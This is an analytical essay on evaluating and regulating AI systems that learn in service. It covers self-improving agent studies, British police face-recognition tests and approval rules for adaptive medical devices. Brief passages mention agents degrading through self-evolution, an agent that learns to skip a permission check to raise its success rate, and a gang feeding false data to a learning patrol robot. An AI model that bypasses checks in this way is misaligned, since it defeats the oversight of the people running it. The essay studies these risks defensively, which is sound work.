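A system can forget some of what it learned while its average score stays the same. Suppose the robot's test has 50 staged drug deals and 150 staged thefts. The earlier version detects 45 deals and 135 thefts, and the later version detects 30 deals and all 150 thefts. Both have a detection rate of 90%, although the later version misses 20 deals instead of five. The evaluators would notice only if they counted each kind of offence separately, or listed the cases that the earlier version got right and the later version got wrong.

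### Agents that improved

*PRECEPT* (Shahmansoori, 2026) reports gains of 40 to 55 percentage points as agents met a series of problems after minimal training. The agent learns by keeping a table of rules, while its underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2024, stays unchanged. Each rule links an exact set of conditions to the answer that worked. When a rule fails, the agent halves its confidence in it, and after two failures in a row deletes it.

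The problems are artificial. In one, a port is closed and the agent has to find out which of four alternatives will accept a shipment. A mathematical function picks the right port from the conditions, and nobody could work out its choice by reasoning, so two nearly identical situations may have unrelated answers. An agent that guesses is right 25% of the time and one that remembers the exact situation can be right every time, so large gains are unsurprising. Shahmansoori describes the set-up as a stress test for exact recall and accepts that less exact methods may do better where similar situations have similar answers.

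In a city square, no two people hand over a package in quite the same way, so the robot has to apply what it learned from one courier to the next. The agent's separate rules protect it from forgetting, because adding a rule doesn't change the others. A robot that generalises has less of this protection, because what it learns about one person also changes its verdicts on others.

Shahmansoori also reports that the agent's success rate on the first try was 41.1 points higher than Reflexion's. Reflexion is another design for agents that learn from their mistakes. This is good evidence about which design works better on these problems, but it compares the agents after training, so it doesn't measure how much either improved.

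An average gain of 40 points can hide new errors. If an agent improves from 50% to 90%, it may now fail some tasks it used to get right, but these can be at most 10% of all tasks, because it fails only 10% in total. A high final success rate therefore limits how many new errors the average can hide, while a large gain that ends at a low rate does not.

*Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) followed a real product through a longer series of changes. The product searches databases and the web to answer questions about sport for users in mainland China. Chen and colleagues ran 30 successive versions on one fixed test set. The average score rose from 78.2 for the first version to 89.0 for the last, with a peak of 89.5 at version 19. The questions stayed the same, so the rise can't be due to easier questions.

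These versions were checked before release, though. The system changed its instructions only after several separate failures pointed to the same fault. Another model audited each proposed change, and the old and new versions then answered a separate set of questions that had not prompted the change. The combined changes had to raise the score by more than the measurement noise. In one round, the system had been adding claims about basketball players without looking them up, so it added an instruction to search before answering factual questions and to admit gaps in the evidence. The score on the separate questions rose from 65.31 to 71.10.

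In the terms used for the patrol robot, these were release updates drafted from field experience. They are good evidence that learning can help when someone tests each version before installing it, but much weaker evidence about a robot that changes while on patrol.

Even with these checks, the score sometimes fell from one version to the next, and the last 11 versions brought no net improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that an update aimed at one kind of failure may harm other tasks. The average score isn't enough to tell how often this happened, because it can stay steady while the set of wrong answers changes. Readability, consistency and relevance make up 30% of the score, and factual correctness, faithfulness to the evidence and expressiveness make up the rest, so the score could also rise while factual correctness fell.

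A separate comparison reduces this concern. A language model graded answers to 500 questions, and the score for factual correctness alone rose from 75.8 for the original system to 86.3 for the improved one. The improved system also had a newly trained model for searching databases, so the gain can't all be attributed to the changes in its instructions.

Reusing one test set for thirty rounds creates another problem. If the results influence which changes are kept, later versions will gradually fit those particular questions better. A patrol robot tested repeatedly on the same recordings could likewise score better on them without performing any better in the square.

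### Keeping experience or starting afresh

A rising series of scores doesn't show how a system without the experience would have done. Ke and colleagues made this comparison by giving agents a growing set of software tools, written procedures or specialist helper agents. At each stage, some agents started afresh, while others kept the notes, instructions or code they had developed earlier. All the agents in the table below used the language model GPT-5 and were tested on tasks separate from those used for learning. One set of tasks came from office work, and the other covered a wider variety of jobs done with software.

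| What was added over time | Tasks | Success of agents that started afresh | Success of agents that kept experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Office | 30.2% | 31.9% to 38.6% |
| Tools | Varied | 12.2% | 7.9% to 11.1% |
| Procedures | Office | 18.9% | 17.8% to 24.1% |
| Procedures | Varied | 8.3% | 6.9% to 9.3% |
| Helper agents | Office | 8.8% | 10.1% to 18.5% |
| Helper agents | Varied | 4.2% | 3.2% to 6.3% |

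The ranges cover different ways of learning, and the rows for tools include only systems in which one agent works alone. On the office tasks, experience usually helped. With a growing set of tools, the best learner completed about 38 more of the 454 tasks than the agent that started afresh. On the varied tasks, most ways of learning did not clearly help. The evidence that learning hurt performance there is weaker than the percentages make it look, because the test with tools had only 63 varied tasks. The worst learner completed five of them, and the agent that started afresh completed between seven and eight on average.

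These results also show that an average guarantees little when most answers are wrong. The best learner with tools completed 38.6% of the office tasks, up from the fresh agent's 30.2%. Because it still failed 61.4%, the two averages can't rule out that it failed every task the fresh agent had completed, although this is very unlikely.

Ke and colleagues therefore scored old and newly introduced tasks separately. When the set of tools grew over time, one method that rewrites an agent's instructions did better on the old varied tasks at the end than when they were first introduced. But each round of learning lowered its success on that round's new tasks by an average of 28.5% from its level just before the round. Neither change was visible in its overall success rate of 11.1%, which was close to the fresh agent's 12.2%. This pattern is almost the reverse of catastrophic forgetting. A patrol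 robot that changed this way would still recognise thieves' old tricks but get worse at detecting new ones.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) uses the word "misevolution" for harmful changes in agents that improve themselves, and considers four pathways: the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow. Ke and colleagues kept the model fixed, but some of their agents got worse along the other three:

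- **Memory.** One method reached 36.9% on the office tasks by storing lessons from past attempts. When it also stored descriptions of the tools, its success fell to 30.3%, about the same as starting afresh.
- **Tools.** Agents that wrote reusable procedures without grounding them in practice sometimes did worse than agents with no learned procedures at all.
- **Workflow.** One method rewrites the code that controls how the agent works. On the varied tasks with a growing set of tools, it lowered success on newly introduced tasks by 11.1%.

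Besides losing abilities, an agent can become less safe while its success rate rises. If it learns to skip a permission check, for example, it might complete more tasks and appear to have improved. Li and colleagues propose assessing safety separately, so that a high score elsewhere cannot make up for a critical violation.

Fresh agents also lost abilities as the number of helper agents grew, failing some tasks that fresh agents with fewer helpers had completed. Ke and colleagues put the largest loss at 34.7% in one place and 46.4% in another. These agents had learned nothing between stages, so learning could not have caused the loss. They often stopped calling on helpers that had been useful before, even though those helpers were still available. An evaluator who tested only the learning agents might have blamed their memories for a problem caused by having more helpers to choose from. Testing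 fresh agents as well helps separate the two causes, much as testing a frozen copy would for the patrol robot.

### From test tasks to a city square

The experiments all had better feedback than a crime detector gets, since no outside source lists the thieves who cross a square unnoticed. Shahmansoori's agent gets feedback after every attempt on whether it was right. When the sports product gave Kobe Bryant's regular-season wins as 920, Chen and colleagues could establish from outside sources that the number was 836.

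Suppose the robot kept a table of rules, as Shahmansoori's agent does, and one in ten of the officers' reports was wrong at random. A correct rule would then appear to fail twice in a row, and be deleted, after about 110 uses on average. A wrong rule could last much longer, since selective labels might mean that no failure was ever recorded for a rule such as "ignore anyone with a pram". An experiment could reproduce this by giving the system results only for the cases it flagged and making some of those results wrong.

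The people in the square also adapt. Shahmansoori tested one kind of change by giving the problems new hidden answers after training, and reports that the agent recovered by 55 percentage points (p = 0.031). But the answers changed only once, and the change did not depend on what the agent had learned, whereas thieves can look for whatever the robot has stopped noticing. A more realistic test would let actors watch the robot for several weeks while it learned, and pay them for every staged theft it missed.

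Errors also have few consequences in these experiments. Shahmansoori's agent could try again up to four times, which raised its success on problems with flight bookings from 94.1% to 99.4%. When a patrol robot raises a false alert, an officer may already have stopped an innocent person before the robot tries again, and a later correct alert doesn't undo the stop.

A single success rate also doesn't show which kind of error has changed, so an experiment on a crime detector would have to report the detection rate and false-alarm rate separately.

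## Records of systems in service

Police forces already use automated detectors on the street, and some publish counts of the results. These records lack the controls of an experiment, but they cover real crowds, real weather and people who want to avoid detection.

### What police detectors do now

None of the police systems described below is known to learn in service, but some police systems may, since a supplier could switch on learning without announcing it.

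*Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* describes the software used in American real-time crime centres, where officers watch a city's cameras. The software labels people, vehicles, bags and weapons, and can alert officers to movement in an empty park at two in the morning or to what looks like a fight. Even in the most sophisticated systems, training takes place before the camera goes into the field. The centres also receive reports from gunshot detectors, but the fact that a sensor reports loud sounds doesn't show how its maker updates it.

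The claim in the press that the K5 patrol robot learns fits poorly with the predefined events that Isaacs and colleagues describe. They also note that some robots can patrol without human supervision. This autonomy doesn't involve learning, because a robot can follow its own route every night for a year and still judge people exactly as it did on the first night.

The best-documented case is live face recognition in Britain. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that at least 13 police forces have used it. A camera films passers-by, and the software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. It raises an alert when the similarity score reaches a threshold. The detection rate here is the percentage of people on the watchlist that the software flags, and the false-alarm rate is the percentage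 of other people that it flags.

Suppliers change this software by releasing updates. But the police also compile a new watchlist for each deployment. The watchlist is a form of stored memory, so the alerts can change even when the software does not.

### Testing one version at one setting

The main British tests came after the Bridges case of 2020, a legal challenge to South Wales Police's use of live face recognition. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested NeoFace V4, the NEC software that South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police were using. The testers sent recruits through the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, saved the footage, and later ran it through the software (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*).

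At a threshold of 0.6, the software detected 89% of the recruits when they were on the watchlist. When they were not, it wrongly flagged about one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 photographs, and about one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. Earlier versions, with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000, had detected about 72% and wrongly flagged about one in 1,000.

Release updates therefore seem to have improved both rates, but the older figures are averages from four earlier deployments, so the crowds and conditions changed along with the software. Running an old version on the 2022 footage would show how much of the gain came from the software.

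Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reports that University of Essex researchers found only eight of 42 matches (19%) correct in six Metropolitan Police trials. The force criticized these findings. That precision is compatible with the rates reported for the earlier software (a 72% detection rate and one false alarm in 1,000) if about one passer-by in 3,000 was on the watchlist.

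The laboratory later used the same footage to test Apollo 4, a rival product from Corsight. The table gives results from the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). Corsight's thresholds run from 1 to 100.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate, 180,000 photographs | Expected false-alarm rate, 1,800 photographs |
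|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | below 1 in 100,000 |

If the threshold were lowered from 55 to 45, the software would detect four or five more of every 100 people on the watchlist, but it would produce seven times as many false alarms. The laboratory also expects false alarms to increase in proportion to the length of the watchlist, so a police force that went from 1,800 photographs to 18,000 would get ten times as many from the same software.

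The size of the watchlist can change the result of a test. At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 18,000 photographs, the laboratory estimated that the software would wrongly flag 0.27% of Black women. It considered the software inequitable because that rate exceeded a police guideline of 0.1%. With 1,800 photographs, the estimate fell to 0.027%, and the laboratory considered the same software equitable.

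Reusing the footage made the comparison between the two products fairer, since both were tested on the same people in the same light. But it also kept the limits of the original test. All five days were bright and sunny, yet Apollo 4's detection rate at threshold 55 ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. The recruits were photographed on the day they walked past the cameras, whereas a police watchlist photograph may be years old.

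The false-alarm rate is also less certain than it appears in the table. At threshold 55, the seven false alarms came from only three of the 401 recruits. The National Physical Laboratory gives a standard error of 0.13 percentage points for its 0.17% rate, so the true rate could be twice as high or close to zero.

### The evidence Essex Police relied on

Essex Police began deploying Corsight's software in August 2024, before the laboratory had tested it. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the officer who authorises the deployments, sets out the evidence that the force used. The force had a legal duty to consider how the technology would affect different groups, but no national test was mandatory. During procurement it therefore relied on two American government tests from 2022, whose results the supplier provided.

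The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured how often face recognition software mistook photographs of two different people for the same person. NIST set the threshold for a match so that this happened for 1 pair in 1,000 among white men. The rates for Black men, Black women and white women were between 0.5 and 1.1 per 1,000, which is good evidence that the errors were spread fairly evenly.

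But that test can't give a false-alarm rate for street use, because there the software compares each face with a whole watchlist. If it wrongly matched one pair in 1,000 and the comparisons were independent, a watchlist of 2,000 would produce a false alarm for about 86% of passers-by. The police therefore have to use a much stricter threshold than NIST did. The algorithm NIST tested was labelled Corsight_003, so the results support the use of Apollo 4 only if someone has shown that the two behave alike.

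The force also took a threshold from a test of another company's product. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, objected to this. The force had said it would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" to keep false alarms equitable, but that figure came from the laboratory's test of NEC's software. Each product has its own scoring scale, and Jennings accepts that a threshold is specific to the software. In practice, the force has used 55 for every deployment. In its own two-day trial in July 2024, with police officers as subjects, a threshold of 45 produced no false alarms.

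Even a test of the right product is easy to misread. Jennings quotes advice from Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, that lowering the threshold to 51 would increase identifications by 1.7% and false alarms by 0.23%. These numbers fit the laboratory's results for a watchlist of 180,000 photographs. Essex's watchlists average about 2,000, and at that size the same change would add only about one false alarm for every 39,000 people.

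### What the Essex counts leave out

By February 2026 the force had recorded 76 deployments, 2,586,230 faces seen, 350 positive alerts, four false alarms and 120 arrests. Taken at face value, these figures give an alert precision of about 99% and a false-alarm rate of about one in 650,000 faces. The laboratory's results would predict about 50 false alarms for that many people and a watchlist of 2,000.

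Some of this difference may be due to chance, because the laboratory's estimate is based on only three recruits. The number of faces seen may also include the same person several times. The force may count a false alarm only when officers approach someone, as they did in the first case it recorded, and not when an operator dismisses an alert after looking at the screen. The difference between four and 50 could therefore come from the counting rule as much as from the software.

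The record also can't include people on the watchlist whom the software missed. In February 2025, Cambridge University researchers tested the system with 188 actors under conditions meant to resemble a live deployment. According to Biometric Update, it identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist at threshold 55, compared with 89% in the laboratory's test at the same threshold. The force's record of 350 correct alerts would look the same whether the software had missed about 40 people on the watchlist, as the 89% rate implies, or about 340, as the 50.7% rate implies.

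The force once looked for missed people itself. On 19 October 2024, its system scanned 39,401 faces in Southend against a watchlist of 1,322 people and produced five alerts, one of them false. Staff later replayed the footage with the threshold at 40 instead of 55, and the software flagged nine people, including the original five. The other four looked like people on the watchlist, so Jennings concludes that the live system had missed them.

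But someone who sets off a false alarm usually looks like a person on the watchlist. At the laboratory's false-alarm rate for threshold 40, a crowd and watchlist of this size would produce about eight false alarms, so it's possible that none of the four people were on the watchlist. Nobody stopped them, so the force can't find out whether they were.

### Three false alarms in nine days

Between 18 and 26 August 2025, the force recorded three false alarms, after one in the previous year. If deployments were spread evenly over that time, a cluster this tight would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Something had probably changed, although the police may simply have deployed the system more often that August.

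The three cases don't seem to share a single cause. In the first, the watchlist photograph was only 1.9 kilobytes, and the system should have rejected it. A poor image had also caused the false alarm in Southend, and the force and Corsight had then reconfigured the software to prevent a recurrence. In the second, the score was 55.19, barely above the threshold, and the two people looked alike.

The third case scored 75.46, and the photograph showed a missing child from the side. No false alarm in the laboratory's test had scored above 61. But the laboratory measured false alarms using a watchlist of custody photographs, which normally show people from the front, so the test may not have included any comparable photographs.

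The force stopped using the system, but accounts differ on why. Jennings says the force paused deployments on 26 August because of the false alarms, but elsewhere lists a pause among the responses to the Cambridge study. Essex Police (2026) and Wilding and Booth link the pause to that study, which had found the system more likely to identify Black people on the watchlist than others on it. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives a third explanation, an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator.

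The system then began requiring a face to be at least 60 pixels in the live image, up from 50, and at least 100 pixels in a watchlist photograph. Corsight also altered the algorithm to reduce the difference between ethnic groups and said that it was working on further improvements. Because several changes were made at once, nobody can tell from later results which of them helped, though each may be sensible. The laboratory's report may also describe an earlier version of the software than the one now in use.

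Deployments resumed in April 2026, and the company has announced no false alarms in 353,000 scanned faces. This is weak evidence that the repairs worked. At the old recorded rate of one in 650,000, an unchanged system would scan 353,000 faces without a false alarm more than half the time.

### Locked systems that age, and Tay

A face recognition system can become less accurate without any change to its software, because the people on the watchlist age after their photographs are taken. Jennings cites a 2019 report by the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights, according to which the software is more likely to miss someone photographed as a child if the photograph is more than five years old. The laboratory's test could not measure this, because its recruits had aged less than a day since they were photographed.

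Davis and colleagues studied ageing in hospital risk models in 2017, and Vela and colleagues studied it in locked models in 2022. In the intensive-care simulations described earlier, the unchanged model also fell behind the updated one as long as the labels were correct.

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy mention Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, as an example of unintended uses that emerge after deployment (*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, 2026). That description is safer than calling Tay a case of harmful learning, because a frozen copy with the same "repeat after me" function might have produced many of the same messages. The GPT-4o failure of April 2025 was of a different kind, because it came from a faulty update that OpenAI released.

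### An agent that improved while its scores stayed flat

A more detailed service record comes from outside policing. *Reliability of AI Agents*, a preliminary working paper by Zhang and Esposito (2026), studies Zara, an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment company micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches. Their form had nine categories, including interruptions, delays and sound quality.

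The average score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but the reviewers had changed. Reviewer A worked on every batch, at first alone. Reviewer B joined in May, scored about half of each later batch, and gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's for the same batches. If B scores half the interviews, the average falls by about 0.4 standard deviations even if the agent performs as before.

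From 9 May to 10 August, the agent's score improved by 0.48 standard deviations after adjustment for the reviewers. The unadjusted average rose by only 0.13 because the change in reviewers lowered it by 0.34 over the same period.

Zhang and Esposito treat each score as the sum of three parts:

score = agent's performance in that batch + reviewer's severity + noise.

Two reviewers who score the same batch are judging the same agent at the same time, so the average gap between their scores measures the difference in their severity, provided that neither gets the harder interviews. As a check, A's scores alone, which require no adjustment for B, rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month. That figure would still be misleading if A had gradually become more lenient.

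B was stricter than A about some things but flagged critical failures 2.2 percentage points less often. They differed most on matters of degree, such as whether a pause was too long, and hardly at all on events such as frozen video.

Officers who judge a patrol robot's alerts could differ in the same way. They would probably agree on whether someone took a bag, but not on whether a man was "loitering". If a new officer accepts more loitering alerts as correct, the recorded false-alarm rate will drop even though the robot has not changed. A police force could detect this by having two officers judge some of the same alerts independently.

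The agent's performance also moved when the company had recorded no change to it. The company installed three updates that affected the agent's behaviour, in April and July. But the largest jump, 0.34 standard deviations, came in late May, seven weeks after the April update. Zhang and Esposito consider three explanations:

- Someone at the company changed a setting that the code records did not cover.
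- The supplier of the underlying AI model altered it without changing its name.
- The applicants changed. Software jobs, for example, rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May.

We can't tell from the data which of these explanations is right. The first two would be unrecorded changes to the agent, and the third would be environment drift. None of them involves learning from experience, but if the agent had also been learning, an analyst might easily have named learning as the cause. The second explanation also matters for any detector that relies on another company's model, because the police could truthfully say that they had changed nothing since the test even if the supplier had replaced the model.

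Zhang and Esposito use this unexplained movement to estimate how long an evaluation stays useful. Let *P* be the variance of the estimate just after an evaluation, and let *q* be the variance that unexplained movement adds each week. After *s* weeks, the variance is *P* + *qs*. The uncertainty is then as large as a change of size *D* when

*s* = (*D*² − *P*) / *q*.

They set *D* to 0.20 standard deviations, the change in the score around the April update and the largest around any update. The formula gave about five weeks, but the 95% range ran from one week to 21. The formula also treats the movement as gradual, whereas most of it came in a few jumps. Five weeks is therefore a rough figure for this agent and isn't suitable as a retesting schedule for other operators.

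The April update also shows why a single score is not enough. Around that date, the overall score rose, but so did the share of interviews with a critical failure, by 4.7 percentage points. The agent may not have caused all of those failures. When an applicant lost the connection and rejoined, a fault in the recording system could overwrite the first recording with the second, and a reviewer who watched the result might blame the agent.

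People can also disagree about a service record because they choose different measures. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal justice to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool was unfair because its false-positive rates differed by race. The developer used the same data to argue that it was fair by another standard, calibration, which requires that a given score mean the same risk for every group.

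Support requests that applicants sent to the company provided a second source of evidence about Zara. Requests about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to requests about technical problems, which agrees with the adjusted scores and not with the flat average. Police could similarly compare a robot's recorded error rate with complaints from people wrongly stopped, though many of those people may never complain.

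The agreement supports the conclusion that the agent improved, but it doesn't show why. The company evaluated the whole service, so there was no unevaluated part to compare it with, and its change log doesn't link any repair to a particular finding. Zhang and Esposito conclude that, to identify the reason, the company would have had to plan from the start to vary how intensively it evaluated the agent and to record the reason for each change when making it.

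## Rules for approving and retesting machines that change

The company behind Zara could change its agent whenever it liked, but the maker of a medical device usually needs a regulator's permission. Much of the detailed thinking about how to approve machines that learn therefore comes from medicine. A regulator has four basic options: require the maker to lock the machine, require a retest of every update, approve a range of changes in advance, or let the machine learn while someone monitors its errors. A city that wanted to put the patrol robot on the street would have the same options.

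### Locking the machine

A locked robot is still the same machine a year after its original test, and an expert can rerun a disputed alert. Locking also limits the damage from people who want to mislead the robot. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2022) points out that an attack on a locked system affects only individual outputs, while false data fed to a learning system could affect everything it does afterwards. A gang could stage a few dozen harmless exchanges of small packages, wait for officers to dismiss the alerts, and teach a learning robot to ignore drug deals.

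China's medical device regulator does not allow a device to learn while in use, and it requires identical inputs to produce identical results, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked versions, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence*.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, argue that the distinction between locked and adaptive systems misses the central risks, which come from instability and two forms of environment drift. An unstable model can give very different verdicts on nearly identical inputs. In concept drift, the same evidence comes to mean something different. For example, once couriers start using the square, handing over a package is weaker evidence of a drug deal. In covariate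 shift, only the mix of cases changes. A locked robot can have all three problems. *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?* similarly argues that a locked algorithm trained on outdated data could do more harm than one that adapts.

This is a strong argument against treating a lock as proof of safety, but a weaker one against locking. A city could lock its robot and still check regularly whether the square had changed. The checks would be easier to interpret, because learning could not have caused any rise in errors. The main drawback of locking is that repairs are slow. A locked robot that flags half of all couriers will keep doing so until the maker prepares an update and someone approves it.

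### Retesting every update

A retesting policy allows repairs but treats each new version as a new machine. This lets testers catch a bad version before it is used on anyone in the square, but it delays updates. Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*, say that a full reassessment of a medical device generally takes many months. A robot that learned from each of its 145 daily alerts would need 145 reassessments a day. In practice, this policy turns an adaptive system into one that changes only through release updates.

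A regulator can save time by retesting only the important updates, but then someone has to define "important". In China, a change to a device's algorithm normally counts as major and goes back to the regulator. A change that comes only from new training data counts as major if it makes a statistically significant difference to performance since the last registration. But significance depends on how many cases are tested as well as on the size of the change. If an update raised the robot's false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%, a test on 100 innocent people at the usual 5% significance level would miss the rise about two times in three. The maker could then treat the update as minor and handle it internally.

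European medical device law has a different gap. According to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, the law requires a new assessment for any significant change to an algorithm and has no explicit provision for algorithms that teach themselves after approval. Makers may respond by locking their models.

### How small losses add up

Suppose the city lets a new version of the robot replace the old one if its false-alarm rate is at most half a percentage point higher. That margin is reasonable for a single update, since the new version may be better in other ways. But four updates in a row could each add half a point and pass, tripling the rate from 1% to 3%. Researchers who study drug trials call this bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the one before.

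*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the problem for diagnostic software, with an imaginary maker that kept proposing new versions. A version was acceptable if it improved on the detection rate or the false-alarm rate of the version it was compared with and worsened neither by more than five percentage points. The table shows the rates at the end of three simulations under six approval policies, with the false-alarm rate first and the detection rate second in each cell.

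| Approval policy | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals get better and worse in turn | Maker retrains on more and more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 21.3%, 78.8% | 30.3%, 69.7% | 31.2%, 57.4% |
| Approve everything | omitted | 28.8%, 71.1% | 4.2%, 95.8% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 28.1%, 71.5% | 19.9%, 80.1% | 4.4%, 95.6% |
| Compare with the first version | 22.2%, 77.9% | 25.1%, 74.9% | 4.2%, 95.8% |
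| Compare with all approved versions and limit bad approvals | 21.9%, 77.8% | 20.1%, 79.9% | 4.6%, 95.2% |
| The same, with more leeway after proven improvements | 21.8%, 77.7% | 20.1%, 79.9% | 4.5%, 95.4% |

In the first simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns. After two such updates, both measures were 1.25 points worse. The policy of comparing each proposal with the latest approved version let through about nine updates, and the false-alarm rate rose from 21.3% to 28.1%. (Feng and colleagues left out the policy of approving everything because it always ended with a useless program.)

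Comparing every proposal with the first version prevented most of this damage, but it worked badly in the second simulation. The first version in that simulation was poor and the proposals soon improved on it, so later proposals could be much worse than earlier ones and still pass. The policy approved more than 40 versions, many of them unacceptable compared with versions it had already approved.

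The last two policies avoid both problems by comparing a proposal with every version approved so far. The first also allows an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any 15 rounds. Each test uses some of this allowance, which becomes available again once the test is far enough in the past. The second policy tolerates more mistakes from a maker who also produces proven improvements. Feng and colleagues reward improvements rather than approvals because a maker could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two similar versions.

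In the third simulation, locking the detector at its first version left it with a false-alarm rate of 31.2% at the end of the run, while every policy that allowed updates brought the rate below 5%. The careful policies took longer to get there. Their detection rate averaged 82.5% over the whole run, compared with 92.2% for approving every update.

All three simulations assume a stable population. In another, where the ranking of old and new versions kept changing, the policy that limited bad approvals ended with a false-alarm rate of 36.8%, compared with 22.8% for the version that never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem, since the earlier guarantees hold only if the data come from one unchanging population. A square where thieves adapt to the robot doesn't meet that condition. Feng and colleagues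 suggest that experts could do a comprehensive review every couple of years, with updates approved automatically in between.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

In a predetermined change control plan, the maker states in advance what may change, how it will test each change and what results are acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper and issued its current guidance in August 2025. As Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) explain in *AEGIS*, once the FDA has approved a plan, the maker can install changes within the plan's limits without another application. The guidance is not binding. Devices on the market are still generally locked, and even a change within the plan needs controlled validation.

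A plan for the patrol robot might let the alert threshold move between 78 and 85 and allow retraining on confirmed results, but forbid the robot from storing faces or looking for new kinds of offence. Before installing each version, the maker might have to show in new staged trials that its false-alarm rate is below 1.5% and its detection rate is above 85%.

Gilbert and colleagues favour such plans because the plans keep most of the protection of ordinary approval. The regulator still sets limits before anyone uses the device, but the limits cover a range of behaviour instead of a single version. Gilbert and colleagues add that the regulator must be sufficiently involved in reviewing data from real use. Some of them may have had an interest in faster approval, since their article lists Ada Health, a health software company, among their affiliations. Hatherley and Sparrow find the FDA's early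 proposals weak on reviewing such data, because the proposals gave little indication of how anyone would monitor the devices and even suggested that makers could do it themselves. Feng and colleagues also note that a maker has every reason to list as many possible changes as the FDA will allow.

A plan can also permit bio-creep if it measures each version against the last one. Afdideh and colleagues built software that prevents this by comparing each version with a fixed reference, and tried it on a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program's first version had a detection rate of 72.3%. A later version's rate was 70.2%. This was above the minimum of 65%, but it fell below the reference by more than the permitted 1.5 percentage points, so the software sent the version for clinical review.

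In another trial, Afdideh and colleagues fed the program badly corrupted data. The new version's detection rate fell to 42.8%, and the software rejected it and warned that the version already in use was also failing on the same data. Going back to the old version is therefore not always an option, although people often assume it is. If the square has changed so much that neither version works, the robot should stop raising alerts. The researchers constructed these cases to check that the software made the intended decisions, so the trials don't show how well it would catch unplanned failures.

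### Letting it learn under monitoring

Babic and colleagues propose continuous, cooperative monitoring of how systems work in changing environments. The best argument for this is that a monitor can detect a rise in errors whatever caused it, which matters because no plan can list everything that will happen in a city square. The robot could also stop flagging couriers within days. But a monitor only reacts to errors that have already happened, so its value depends on how many must occur before it detects a rise.

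Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the robot's false-alarm rate has risen above 1%. The test should give a needless warning at most 5% of the time and detect a real rise of a given size 80% of the time. With *p*₀ for the old rate and *p*₁ for the new one, the number of cases needed is about

*n* = (1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 80%. For a rise from 1% to 3%, the formula gives (0.164 + 0.144)² / 0.02², or about 240 people known to be innocent.

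| Change the auditor wants to detect | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| False-alarm rate rises from 1% to 3% | about 240 innocent people |
| False-alarm rate rises from 1% to 2% | about 790 innocent people |
| False-alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.5% | about 2,800 innocent people |
| Detection rate falls from 90% to 80% | about 70 offences |
| Detection rate falls from 90% to 85% | about 250 offences |

When the counts are small, the formula slightly underestimates the number of people needed. With 240 people, the auditor would have to wait for six false alarms before giving a warning, and would detect a true rate of 3% only 73% of the time. About 260 people would raise this to 80%. The calculation also treats the old rate of 1% as exact, but the original test was compatible with anything from 0.6% to 1.5%, so a new reading of 1.5% would not prove that the robot had changed.

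Repeated checks raise the risk of a mistake, just as repeated tests of new versions do. If the auditor runs 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a needless warning, the chance of at least one needless warning is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest solution is to lower the chance for each check to 0.25%, which keeps the overall chance just under 5%. But each check then needs about 450 innocent people instead of 240.

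The auditor can do better by adding each month's cases to the earlier ones and testing the growing total. Successive results then overlap, so the checks don't need to be quite as strict. Feng and colleagues used group-sequential tests, which are based on this idea. The auditor decides in advance how to divide the 5% among the planned checks, a method called alpha-spending. With 20 evenly spaced and equally strict checks, each can have a little under a 1% chance of a needless warning.

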